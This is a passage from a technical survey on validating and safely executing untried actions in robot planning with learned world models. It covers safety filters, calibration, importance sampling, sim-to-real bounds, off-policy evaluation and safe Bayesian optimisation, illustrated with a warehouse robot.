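Safety filters in a learned latent space combine the two. For each latent state, the filter estimates how close the robot would come to failure even if it did its best to avoid it. The robot carries out the planner's next action if that action leads to a state from which the robot can still avoid failure. Otherwise, a learned fallback policy takes over.

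Such a filter depends on accurate predictions from the world model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that drives into a dangerous area missing from the model's training data. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The paper's filter, UNISafe, adds the disagreement within an ensemble to the latent state and counts any step where that disagreement exceeds a threshold as a failure. It therefore avoids both known dangers and positions from which the robot's every move is uncertain.

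UNISafe counts only the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. If five models all predict that a block will slide between 1 and 5 cm, the range reflects randomness in the outcome and more data wouldn't narrow it, so UNISafe ignores it. If one model predicts 1 cm and another predicts 5 cm, at least one of them is wrong, and UNISafe counts that disagreement as uncertainty.

The threshold comes from conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to set a limit with a known error rate. Seo and colleagues had only familiar examples, so the calibration limits how often familiar actions raise a false alarm, but not how many unfamiliar dangers the filter misses. In tests on the simulated car, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. With a higher threshold, it recognised only 43% of unsafe states and 98% of safe ones. With a lower threshold, it recognised 96% of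 unsafe states and 85% of safe ones. A score based only on the predicted state recognised 56% of unsafe states, which is consistent with the poor results of similar novelty scores in tests by Tian and colleagues.

A simulated arm then had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one, from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
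|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ignores uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a failure rate ten percentage points lower than the filter that ignored uncertainty, but most of that difference became timeouts rather than successes. With the cruder uncertainty measure, which doesn't separate randomness from lack of data, the robot failed slightly less often than with UNISafe, but it completed the task less often than with no filter at all.

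Seo and colleagues trained the filter on 720 recorded attempts at the block-stacking game Jenga, then used a real robot arm to replay 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the filter that ignored uncertainty. With UNISafe running, a person steering the arm could still tilt and pull blocks carefully. The replays test how well the filter stops bad actions, but not how often it would refuse an unusual but safe one.

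### How many safe actions a filter refuses

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured those refusals directly. A CEM planner steered a simulated ball through a maze with one randomly placed block, and the ball braked whenever the filter refused an action. Mootz et al. used conformal calibration on unsafe examples to set each of three filters to accept about 2% of unsafe actions, then counted the safe actions each one refused.

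| Filter uses | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 72% | 48% |
| The planner's latent state | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| A latent state trained for prediction and safety together | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| A separate latent state trained only for safety | 16% | 72% | 7% |

The first two filters refused so much because their latent states held little information about the block. To check this, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes in which the same push was safe with the block in one place and unsafe with it in another. The filter on the planner's latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, so it could refuse the unsafe push only by refusing the safe one too. The filter with its own encoder was correct in 86% of pairs.

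The filter on the planner's latent state accepted about 2% of unsafe actions overall, but 15% of those in which the block was the danger.

Stricter filters refuse more safe actions. When Mootz and colleagues allowed only 0.2% of unsafe actions through, the best filter refused 28% of safe actions and the other two refused about two-thirds. They measured these rates on random actions. The rates could be worse for actions that a planner selects, a case they leave for later work. They also tested only one maze and one world model.

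A better encoder can't recover information that the sensors never recorded. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. In 85% of trials with an ordinary camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in time. With infrared images added, it lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

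### Keeping the search near the data

A planner can avoid drawing unfamiliar candidates instead of rejecting them afterwards. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that takes over from a trained robot policy when the policy stops making progress. The planner uses CEM, starting from the policy's suggested actions and making random changes that follow patterns in recorded actions. If two joints usually move together in the recordings, they usually move together in the candidates. In the main tests, each candidate had 60 numbers to vary, but the planner varied them only along the 13 patterns that accounted for 98% of the variation in the recordings.

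Across 3,000 simulated trials of ten kitchen tasks, the success rate rose from 72.6% to 81.5%. On a subset of four tasks, replacing the recorded patterns with generic smooth noise lowered it from 80.9% to 76.2%. A real robot arm opened a lunchbox in 60% of 50 trials with the planner and 40% of 120 trials without it.

The planner completed 369 simulated trials that the policy would have failed, but failed 102 that the policy would have completed. On one task, the model predicted that the robot would grasp a thin wine bottle when it didn't, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over. Drawing from recorded patterns therefore reduces model exploitation but doesn't prevent it.

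It also limits what the planner can find, because an action that needs a movement outside the 13 patterns has a hit probability of zero. Broader training data give the planner more to choose from. On one task, the gain was 27 percentage points when the data included demonstrations of other tasks, but 15 points when they contained only the policy's own runs.

A walking robot's recorded actions coordinate its joints, while ordinary Gaussian noise makes each joint twitch separately. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a network to turn a short random code into four actions that resemble the recordings for the robot's current state. The world model learns to predict the effects of these codes, and the planner searches over codes instead of directly over actions.

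For this to work, the codes of recorded actions must follow the same normal distribution from which the planner draws. A training penalty based on KL divergence enforces this. The paper proves that the model's average error on the planner's first candidates is at most

(average error on recorded actions) + B√(KL/2)

where B is the largest possible error and KL measures the mismatch between the two distributions. A KL of 0.02, for example, adds at most 0.1B.

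Average success on goals 80 steps away rose from 42% to 62% across four simulated tasks and three world models. On AntMaze, success on goals two maze cells away rose from 0.4% to 38%. In a test with one of the world models, the gains disappeared without the KL penalty. None of these tests measured whether the robot reached its goal safely.

The bound covers only one prediction step and the first round of candidates. In later rounds, CEM can move its search away from familiar codes. On a two-room task, CEM reached 69% of the most distant goals, while picking the best of the first candidates reached 94%. Like Liu and colleagues' generator, the network may miss a manoeuvre that isn't in the recordings.

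### Retraining on the planner's own plans

A third approach is to train the world model on the unfamiliar actions the planner chooses. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) tests a version called online world modelling. The planner makes a plan with the world model, and a simulator runs the plan to get the true result. That result goes into the training data, the model trains on it, and the cycle repeats.

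This mostly failed. With a planner that uses derivatives, success stayed at 76% on PushT and 80% on Wall. It rose from 68% to 88% on PointMaze, but CEM with the original model reached 92%. A second method trained the model on actions and states altered slightly to make its predictions as wrong as possible. With the same planner, success rose to 92% on PushT, 96% on Wall and 98% on PointMaze. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that this kind of planner needs a model whose predictions change smoothly with the actions, and that extra data alone don't provide one.

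The result is weaker evidence about sampling-based planners, because the researchers measured the gap between predicted and true results on PointMaze, where CEM had almost none. Tian and colleagues also found that CEM lost no solved problems on that task, so retraining had little to fix. But on Wall, correcting the training data greatly improved CEM in their tests.

Retraining can expand the range of actions a planner can use, which penalties and familiar proposals can't do, because it adds new actions to the data. But those actions have to be tried first. A simulator can try them safely, although the new data will then contain its errors. Without a simulator, the robot has to try plans that may have been wrongly judged safe.

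### An exact price for caution

For simpler planning problems, researchers can calculate how much a planner loses by being cautious. Roni Stern and Brendan Juba introduced safe action-model learning in 2017. It applies when a list of true-or-false facts describes the world, such as "the door is open" or "the robot is in aisle 4". Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it works, and effects, which are the facts it changes.

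The learner uses records of successful plans. It treats any fact that held every time an action worked as a precondition of that action, and it never allows an action that isn't in the records. If the lights were on every time a robot drove down aisle 4, the learner treats light as a precondition until the records include a successful trip in the dark.

Every plan made with this model works. The learned preconditions always include the real ones, so the robot never tries an action that can't succeed. The learner can miss an effect only if the fact it makes true was already true before the action in every record. That fact is then among the learned preconditions, so the prediction is still correct.

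The price is that the planner may find no plan for a problem that has a solution. The number of records limits how often this happens. With n facts and A actions, each action can require each fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it. This gives about 3^(nA) possible models. A model that rules out the demonstrated solution to more than a share ε of problems has at most a (1 − ε)^m chance of allowing all m recorded plans, but the learned model always allows them all. Adding up these chances over every possible model shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the planner leaves at most a share ε unsolved if

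m ≥ [nA ln 3 + ln(1/δ)] / ε

For 10 facts and 5 actions, about 1,160 records are enough to keep the unsolved share below 5% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 2.5% takes twice as many records.

The guarantee holds only if actions have fixed outcomes, the records are complete and accurate, and preconditions are simple lists of facts. If the floor may be wet but the records don't include wetness, a plan can fail. The limit on unsolved problems also requires that new problems come from the same source as the recorded ones, and that the planner always finds a plan if the model allows one. Steering angles and friction aren't true-or-false facts, so the formula doesn't apply directly to the warehouse robot's paths.

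Even where the guarantee applies, it is weak for rare actions. If one job in 1,000 requires a special manoeuvre, a planner that fails at every such job can still meet the 5% target. Ruling that out requires ε below 0.001, which takes about 58,000 records. If the people who made the records always stopped instead of attempting the manoeuvre, no number of records would be enough.

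## How can an untried action be validated before it is used?

If nobody has ever steered through the half-blocked aisle, there is no record of whether the manoeuvre works. The planner chose it because the robot's model predicted it would work, so running the same model again adds no evidence. If a shelf is missing from the map, it will still be missing in the second run.

Researchers often make this mistake. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) surveyed ten years of *Management Science* for papers that fitted a model to data, used it to choose a policy, such as a set of prices, and reported the expected gain. Of 55 such papers, 53 estimated the gain with the same kind of model they had used to choose the policy, and 35 of those used the same fitted model. The "winner's curse" in the title is another name for the optimizer's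 curse.

The most common defence, used in 25 papers, was that the model predicted well. Bastani and colleagues show with an example why this isn't enough. Suppose a setting can range from 0 to 1. Its benefit rises steadily from 0 to 100 as the setting goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops to 0 at a setting of 1. A straight line through the origin fits this well, with a typical error of about 6. But the line keeps rising, so the optimiser picks a setting of 1, where the model predicts a benefit of 99.5 and the true benefit is 0. A second analyst who fits a line to fresh data will get the same line and confirm the choice.

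More flexible models can fail like this too. Where data are scarce, they pull their estimates towards simple patterns, and two models trained on separate data may do so in the same way. Bastani and colleagues also built synthetic data that imitate an agency's real problem of assigning refugees to 43 locations so that more of them find work. In these data, no assignment could raise the employment rate, but evaluation with the fitted models gave estimated gains of around 60%.

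### A second simulator

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In a batch of 1,000 candidates, an average of about 0.95 safe ones and 10 unsafe ones pass the warehouse robot's model, so about 9% of those that pass are safe. A second simulator with the same accuracy, and with errors independent of the first model's, would reject 99% of the unsafe ones, leaving about 0.9 safe candidates and 0.1 unsafe ones. About 90% of the remaining candidates would then be safe.

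If the second simulator shares half of the first one's false passes, about five unsafe candidates remain, and the chance is 15%. Even if it shares a tenth of them, the chance is 47%. The second simulator's overall accuracy is the same in all three cases, so testing it on ordinary driving wouldn't show which case applies.

Simulators that use the same inputs share any errors in those inputs. If a shelf is missing from the map, two physics engines written by different companies will both simulate the robot driving through it without a collision. A crude geometric check based on a new scan of the aisle may therefore be more useful than a detailed simulator that uses the old map.

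The second simulator also has to be kept out of the search. If the planner learns from each rejection and tries again, it will move towards plans that both simulators get wrong. The second simulator will then have helped choose the action, so it no longer checks the action independently.

An engineer can measure the overlap by running the second simulator on candidates that passed the first but failed when tried, for example in a test hall with foam shelves. To reach the 90% figure, the second simulator must pass no more than about 1% of them. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 such candidates, and the second simulator must reject them all.

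### What a clean record proves

The number 300 comes from a rule for independent trials. If an action fails with probability ε, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − ε)^n. This drops to 5% when n is about 3/ε, because ln 20 is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

By this rule, 300 clean trials show that the failure rate is below 1%, and 30,000 show that it is below 0.01%. Robot experiments usually have far fewer trials. The filter with infrared images lifted the pan of wax in all 20 trials, but its failure rate could still be as high as 14%. One failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

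The trials also have to resemble later use. Three hundred runs without a failure on a dry floor don't establish any upper limit on the failure rate on a wet one. The count has to start again if the engineer changes the plan or the software that carries it out.

Kalra and Paddock applied this rule to self-driving cars in 2016. Road accidents in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

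Waymo's driverless taxi service had reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. At the rate for human drivers, that distance would produce about 1.4 deaths on average, with about a one in four chance of none, so even a record with no deaths would be weak evidence about the death rate. The rates of more common events can be estimated from fewer miles. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's researchers reported 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths than they would expect from human drivers. This is evidence about the driving system as a whole in the cities where it operates, but it doesn't show whether a manoeuvre the system has never made is safe.

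A low failure rate also doesn't measure how bad a failure would be. Action B, which has a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 100,000, has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a loss. After such a run, the engineer would correctly conclude that B fails less than once in 1,000 times. But at that failure rate, B could still lose up to 100 per trial on average, while Action A always loses 1. To show that B's average loss is below 1, the engineer would need 300,000 clean trials and would have to know that no loss can exceed 100,000, because no number of clean trials can limit the average if losses have no maximum.

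### Testing many candidates

A record with no failures is weaker evidence if the engineer tested many candidates to find it. Suppose 100 candidates get 300 trials each, and every one of them has a true failure rate of 1.5%. There is a 66% chance that at least one completes its trials without failing, and applying the 3/n rule to that candidate would wrongly put its failure rate below 1%.

The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, the limit becomes ln(100/0.05)/n, or about 7.6/n, so each candidate needs about 760 clean trials instead of 300. The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching about 12.2/n for 10,000, but the stated confidence doesn't hold without the correction.

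Restarting the count after each failure has the same effect as testing more candidates. If an action fails 1% of the time, an engineer who keeps testing will always eventually get 300 clean trials in a row, after about 1,900 trials on average.

Another option is to choose a candidate with one set of trials and test it again with a new set, which is also the easiest way to get an unbiased estimate of its performance. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections for experiments in which a company adopts the best of the options tested, and found that none was best in every case. For estimating the winner's true performance, splitting the data worked best when the options were similar, and the uncorrected average worked best when one option was much better than the rest.

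A robot that keeps adopting new plans for years needs a correction for an unlimited number of tests. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, divide a fixed error allowance among the tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of the allowance, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on, and the shares add up to 1. With a total allowance of 5%, the chance of ever approving an unsafe plan stays below 5%. By the 100th test, the limit for a clean record is about 12/n. Their full method wastes less of the allowance because when a test approves a plan, its share is reused for later tests.

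### Testing one plan under rare conditions

Simulated trials need few resources, so an engineer can run far more of them than real ones. But showing that a plan fails less than once in a million simulated runs still takes three million runs without a failure. Importance sampling can reduce this number. Here the rare event is a failure of one fixed plan, and the sampler draws the conditions the plan might meet, such as gusts, floor grip and starting position.

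*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* gives a guarantee for a finite number of runs. The method first explores the conditions in simulation to learn roughly where failures lie. It then draws a share α of its test conditions from that region and the rest from the normal range. Because some draws always come from the normal range, no draw's weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure rate is below

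average + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where N is the number of runs, and the average and the variance V are those of the weighted results. A run without a failure counts as zero.

If no run fails, the first two terms vanish. With 95% confidence and half the draws from each source, the limit is then about 17/N, much worse than the 3/N from plain counting. The method helps only if it finds failures and draws them often enough to make V small. In a test with one car braking behind another, about 0.85% of starting conditions led to a crash. The gap between the limit and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with about 1/√N for plain counting. For a simulated quadrotor drone, the learned region missed some of the failures, and the gain was small. After a million runs, the limit was 1.38% with the method and 1.43% with plain counting, while the true rate was about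 1.37%.

### When the test misses a way to fail

Without the draws from the normal range, a missed region can make the estimate badly wrong with no sign of the error. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove this for a case with two ways to fail. Suppose a sideways push on the robot follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The robot tips over if the push exceeds 4 to the left or 3 to the right. The true failure rate is about 0.14%, nearly all of it from pushes to the right.

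An engineer who knows only about the left side centres the sampler on a push of 4 to the left. About half of the draws tip the robot over, and after 10,000 runs the estimated rate of tipping is about 0.003%, with an apparent error of 2%. The true rate is 44 times as high, because a push of more than 3 to the right also tips the robot over. This sampler would draw such a push about once in a trillion draws, so repeating the test would give the same wrong answer. If half of the 10,000 draws had come from the normal range, about seven of them would have tipped the robot over to the right.

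This also happens with realistic simulators. In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) tested two standard methods on a wheeled robot, a racing car that MPPI steers round a corner, and an F-16 fighter with a system that pulls it out of dives. The methods underestimated the failure rates by 91% to 100%, although the failures weren't very rare, with true rates between 0.4% and 0.7%. For the F-16, the two methods used 900,000 samples or more and estimated a rate of practically zero, while that many ordinary simulations would have contained almost 4,000 failures.

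Kruse and colleagues' method trains a network to map the possible outcomes onto a bell-shaped distribution, then searches that distribution. Its average estimate was within about 5% of the true rate for the racing car, but nearly 50% too high for the wheeled robot and more than 60% too low for the F-16.

Arief and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure instead of estimating it exactly. For a robot that is being pushed, their method assumes that a stronger push is always at least as dangerous as a weaker one. If the robot survives a forward push of 10 newtons combined with a sideways push of 5, it will then survive any combination in which neither push is stronger. The method counts every combination not shown to be safe this way as a failure, so it can't leave out a region of failures. With few tests, however, the limit may be far too high. The assumption also fails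 if one push can cancel out another, because a stronger push may then be safer.

All of these guarantees are about the simulator, not the real aisle.

### Who supplies the gap between simulation and reality?

To turn a simulated result into a limit on real harm, an engineer needs to know how wrong the simulator can be. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove a limit of the form

real cost ≤ simulated cost + [γL/(1 − γ)] × D

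D is the average distance between the next state the simulator predicts and the actual next state. L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states. γ is the discount per step, so 1/(1 − γ) is the planning horizon, as before.

Suppose γ is 0.95 and the simulator is off by 1 cm per step. If a 1 m change in position changes the expected cost by 1, then L is 1 and the allowance for the gap is 0.19. But in a narrow aisle, 10 cm may separate a clean pass from a collision that costs 1. L is then about 10 and the allowance is 1.9. That is more than the cost of the collision, so the limit still holds but can't show that the manoeuvre is safe.

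D and L are also unknown before the robot acts. Estimating them takes data from the real system, so SPiDR, by As and colleagues, uses a substitute. It runs many simulators with different settings, such as friction and mass, and measures how much their predictions of the next state disagree. It multiplies this disagreement by a constant λ and adds the result to the cost of each step while it trains a policy. The guarantee holds if λ is large enough and the real system is close enough to the simulators. The engineer therefore sets the assumed gap between simulation and reality by choosing λ and the range of settings.

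As and colleagues report that SPiDR kept to its safety limits on two real robots without real-world practice, and performed much better than other methods. This suggests that their range of simulator settings was wide enough for those robots. But like an ensemble penalty, SPiDR's penalty misses any error that all the simulators share, and it can rule out safe actions when the simulators disagree about them.

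### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

Real trials can directly measure the gap between a simulator and reality. In 2025, Badithela and colleagues proposed running the same trials in both, then using the differences to correct the results of a much larger set of simulated runs.

For example, suppose a robot's simulated failure rate is 3% over 10,000 runs. In 100 paired trials, three fail in both simulation and reality, and two more fail only in reality. The real failure rate in these trials is 2 percentage points higher than the simulated one, and adding this difference to the 3% from the 10,000 runs gives an estimate of 5%. The typical error of this estimate is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the 100 real trials alone. Without the simulator, the engineer would need about 240 real trials to reach the same accuracy.

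The number of real trials saved depends on how often the simulator and reality agree on individual trials. If they disagreed often, the differences between their results would be as noisy as the real results. In Badithela and colleagues' tests on robot manipulation, the method saved 20–25% of the real trials.

A poor simulator makes the interval wider but not wrong, so nobody has to assume how large the gap between simulation and reality is. But the 3/n rule still applies to the paired trials. If simulation and reality agree in all 100, runs that pass in simulation and fail in reality could still make up 3% of the total, and thousands of extra simulated runs can't lower that figure.

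The trials must also measure safety, because comparing only success rates can miss a safety gap between simulation and reality. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a robot may place objects as accurately in reality as in simulation while pressing harder than its force limits allow.

More fundamentally, getting the real half of each pair requires carrying out the action. For an untried manoeuvre, the engineer can only measure the gap on other actions, such as gentle turns, and assume it is no larger on this one.

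### Why a log can't evaluate an action nobody took

An engineer can sometimes use logged data to evaluate a new policy without running it. The standard method, inverse probability weighting, uses only the logged decisions that the new policy would also have made. It weights each one by the inverse of the probability that the old policy would make it, so rare decisions count for more. The method doesn't need a model to predict what would have happened under other decisions.

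*Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) responded to Bastani and colleagues' criticism by applying this method to real records from a US resettlement agency. The original model had predicted that better assignments would raise the employment rate by 13.2 percentage points, from a base of 33.7%. Weighting gave an estimate of 14.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8. A model's estimate of its own choice is therefore not always inflated, but the interval is wide and includes zero, so a log may be able to confirm only a little.

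The method requires the old policy to have had some chance of making every decision the new one makes, a condition that Bansak and colleagues call positivity. Suppose the logged drivers steered through the gap once in every 1,000 decisions and otherwise stopped. A log of 10,000 decisions would contain about ten attempts. Even if all ten succeeded, the failure rate could be as high as 26%. If the drivers always stopped, the log would contain no attempts to weight.

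A refinement called augmented weighting starts from a model's prediction and corrects it with the model's errors on matching decisions. It is accurate if either the model or the probabilities are right. But if the log contains no matching decisions, the correction is zero, so the result is just the model's prediction.

The log also becomes less useful as the new policy moves away from the old one. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, describe this as a loss of sample size, because the method gives little weight to much of the data. They therefore search for policies whose improvement the data can confirm. The policy with the strongest evidence in its favour stays close to the old policy and improves on it slightly.

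Tangri and Calliess use weighting to approve policies trained in simulation. A policy already known to be safe runs in the real world and makes its choices partly at random. The method reweights the costs recorded under this safe policy to estimate those of the new policy, and approves the new policy once an upper bound on its average cost falls below the permitted level. Because the bound holds at all sample sizes at once, the engineer can check it after every batch of data and stop as soon as it is low enough.

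This guarantee holds even if the simulator is inaccurate. A poor simulator only produces policies that need more data to approve or that never pass. The data used to test the new policy must not have been used to train or choose it, and a second simulator requires the same independence. Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate simulators and report that the results support the theory.

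The weights limit this method because they can become very large over a long plan. If the new policy makes each of 20 choices 1.1 times as likely as the old one did, a run can have a weight of up to 6.7. If it makes them twice as likely, the weight can reach about a million. Even if none of the n runs has a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate is at best about 3/n times the largest possible weight, which is 20/n in the first case and three million/n in the second. The method caps the weights at a chosen maximum, and if the true weights exceed it, the estimated cost may be too low. The method suits a series of small changes to a working policy much better than a single drastic change, such as a violent swerve.

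### What conformal prediction can repair

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a model's predictions. In the simplest version, an engineer collects cases with known outcomes and finds the margin that covers 95% of the model's errors. A new case from the same source will then fall within the margin at least 95% of the time, whatever the model is.

A safety margin that is enough for most candidate paths can be too small for the one the planner picks, because the planner tends to pick paths whose clearance is overestimated. If a robot's clearance estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm, a margin of 1.64 cm is enough for 95% of all paths. But when the planner picks the path with the highest estimate out of 1,000, that estimate is too high by 2.3 cm on average, and the margin is too small for about 80% of the paths picked this way.

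Fannjiang and colleagues addressed this problem for protein design in 2022, where a model trained on measured proteins proposes new ones. They called it feedback covariate shift, because the data determine the model and the model determines which new cases arise. Their method weights each measured case by how much more likely the design process is to produce it than the original source was. The intervals then have the stated coverage again, even though the model chose the design. In 2024, Prinster and colleagues extended the approach to several rounds, where each round's results influence the next round's choices.

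The repair works only under three conditions. The engineer must know each action's probability under both the original source and the planner. An action must lead to the same outcomes in later use as in the measured cases, so data from a dry floor don't help on an oil patch. The original source must be able to produce every action the planner might choose.

If the last condition barely holds, the interval becomes too wide to be useful, but it isn't misleading. Suppose the planner is 1,000 times as likely to choose an action as the original source was to produce it, which can happen when the planner picks the best of 1,000 draws. With a simple weighted version of the method, the engineer needs about 19,000 measured cases to get a finite 95% interval. With fewer, the interval includes every possible clearance, and the robot should stop.

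Those cases would have to be real runs of candidates from the planner's own proposal distribution, and 99.9% of those candidates hit something. The coverage is also an average over many choices, so a 95% interval for the planner's choices could be right for nearly all gentle turns and wrong for most swerves.

### The checks in order

For the half-blocked aisle, it makes sense to start with checks that take little effort and can rule out the plan, and to leave any that move the robot until last. The robot stops if the plan fails any check.

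1. Fix the plan, the software, the load and the conditions in which the robot may use it. Later evidence applies only to that combination.
2. Search the logs for the same manoeuvre or a close variant. If people have done it, count their attempts as trials, and work out the limit on the failure rate from that number.
3. Measure what the plan relies on. A new scan can show how wide the gap is, and a braking test on the same floor can show how much grip there is, without anyone attempting the manoeuvre. If the plan leaves 2 cm to spare and the scan is accurate to only 3 cm, the plan fails here.
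4. Run the plan in a second simulator that uses the new measurements and has had no part in the search.
5. Look for conditions that make the plan fail, starting with small changes in grip, load and timing. Then estimate the failure rate with fresh runs, drawing some of them from the normal range.
6. Multiply the upper limit on the failure rate by the worst possible loss, and compare the result with what the robot would lose by stopping. If people may be in the aisle, a limit of 1% is far too high, however good the plan looks otherwise.
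7. Try the plan in reality in stages, starting where a failure would do little harm.

The first six checks can show that a plan is bad or that it depends on something nobody has measured. They can't rule out an error that every model and measurement shares, such as missing a floor panel that gives way under a turning robot, so a plan that passes all six can still fail the seventh.

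## How can an untried action be carried out with limited harm?

Before trying a plan in reality, the robot needs a rule for deciding whether the risk is worth taking. Let q be the probability that the action is unsafe, H the average harm if it is, and C the cost of the fallback compared with a successful action. Trying the action is worthwhile when

qH < C

Suppose hitting a shelf does 100 units of harm on average and stopping at the half-blocked aisle does 5, mostly through late deliveries. The robot should then try the manoeuvre only if q, the chance of hitting a shelf, is below 5%. If it is 99% sure that the plan is safe, the expected harm is 1 and it should go ahead, but at 90% the expected harm is 10 and it should stop. The second, independent simulator described earlier raised the chance that a passing candidate is safe from 9% to about 90%, which is still too low here.

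The rule accounts for only one decision, but a trial also provides information for later ones. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the manoeuvre always works and a 10% chance that it always fails. Trying it once costs 10 on average, and each later visit costs 0.5 on average, because the robot stops only if the first attempt failed. Stopping every time costs 5 per visit, so by the third visit trying has the lower expected total cost. This reasoning is acceptable when the harm is a dented box, but if someone could be injured, an operator may want a strict limit on q whatever the savings.

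### When the harm has no reliable average

The rule needs a value for H, the average harm from a failure, which is hard to estimate when the harm is heavy-tailed. Suppose every failure does at least 33 units of harm and the harm follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, so the average is about 100. An engineer who estimated α from 50 recorded failures could only place it between about 1.2 and 2.1, which puts the average harm anywhere from 64 to 227. If q is 3%, the expected harm is between 1.9 and 6.8, so the engineer can't tell whether it is below the fallback's cost of 5. An untried action has no recorded failures, so even this estimate would have to come from other actions.

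If α is 1 or less, the average harm is infinite and the rule rejects every untried action, however small q is. The fallback may also have a tiny chance of causing the same kind of harm, in which case the rule compares two infinite average harms.

A hard limit on harm solves this problem. If no failure can cause harm greater than 1,000, the same range of α gives an average harm per failure between 63 and 119, and an expected harm of at most 3.6. Even with α = 1, the expected harm is 4.4, so the robot can go. An engineer who knows nothing about the tail can use the limit as H, but q must then be below 0.5%.

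Harm has to be limited by physical measures that still work when the planner is wrong. A speed governor in the motor controller meets this requirement, but a speed penalty in the planner's cost function doesn't. Cutting the robot's speed from 1.2 to 0.3 metres per second reduces its kinetic energy by a factor of 16. Weaker motors limit the force it can apply, and closing the aisle to people limits who can get hurt. Low speed doesn't reduce the energy stored in the surroundings, so a slow robot can still bring down a loaded shelf.

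### Spreading out from a known safe setting

If the robot can adjust an action gradually, it can start from a version known to be safe and work outwards. Safe Bayesian optimisation does this for settings such as speed or the strength of a controller's corrections. Sui and colleagues introduced the best-known method, SafeOpt, in 2015. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists uses of SafeOpt and its variants on quadrotor drones, rotating drives, pendulums and walking robots.

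Suppose the warehouse robot takes a turn at 0.5 metres per second and measures a clearance of 6 cm, with an error of at most 1 cm. The engineer knows that the clearance changes by at most 20 cm for each metre per second of speed. The true clearance is at least 5 cm, so any speed up to 0.75 is safe. The robot tries 0.75 and measures 4 cm, which makes speeds up to 0.90 safe. At 0.90 it measures 3 cm, which extends the safe range to 1.00, so the steps get shorter as the clearance shrinks.

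In general, a new setting x′ counts as safe if some setting x that is already in the safe set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

where ℓ(x) is a lower limit on the safety measure at x, d is the distance between the settings, L is the fastest rate at which the measure can change, and h is the lowest acceptable value. SafeOpt calculates ℓ(x) with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every setting. The lower limit is μ − βσ, where β sets the margin. SafeOpt then considers the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, and tries the one it is least certain about. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) explains that the process ends when it can find no new safe settings or no further improvement is possible.

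The guarantee depends on β, which most users set to a constant such as 2 instead of calculating it. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested this shortcut on an artificial function, and 2,862 of 10,000 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. No run did when β was calculated from theory. But the calculation needs an upper limit on the function's norm, a number that grows as the function gets larger and less smooth. Setting this limit to a quarter of the true norm made 1,338 runs unsafe, although the method was supposed to keep the failure rate to 1%.

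*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) argues that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive this limit from what they know about a machine. Choosing a very high limit doesn't solve this, because the method may never leave its starting point. The paper's alternative, LoSBO, bases safety only on L and a maximum measurement error, as in the example of the turn. If both values are right, no trial is unsafe.

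If L is wrong, the first step may be too long. For example, if the clearance can change by 40 cm for each metre per second instead of 20, the step to 0.75 m/s could turn a clearance of 5 cm into an overlap of 5 cm. The engineer can't find L by experiment, because knowing which experiments are safe already requires L. L could come from physics or a detailed simulation, but the simulation may have errors of its own.

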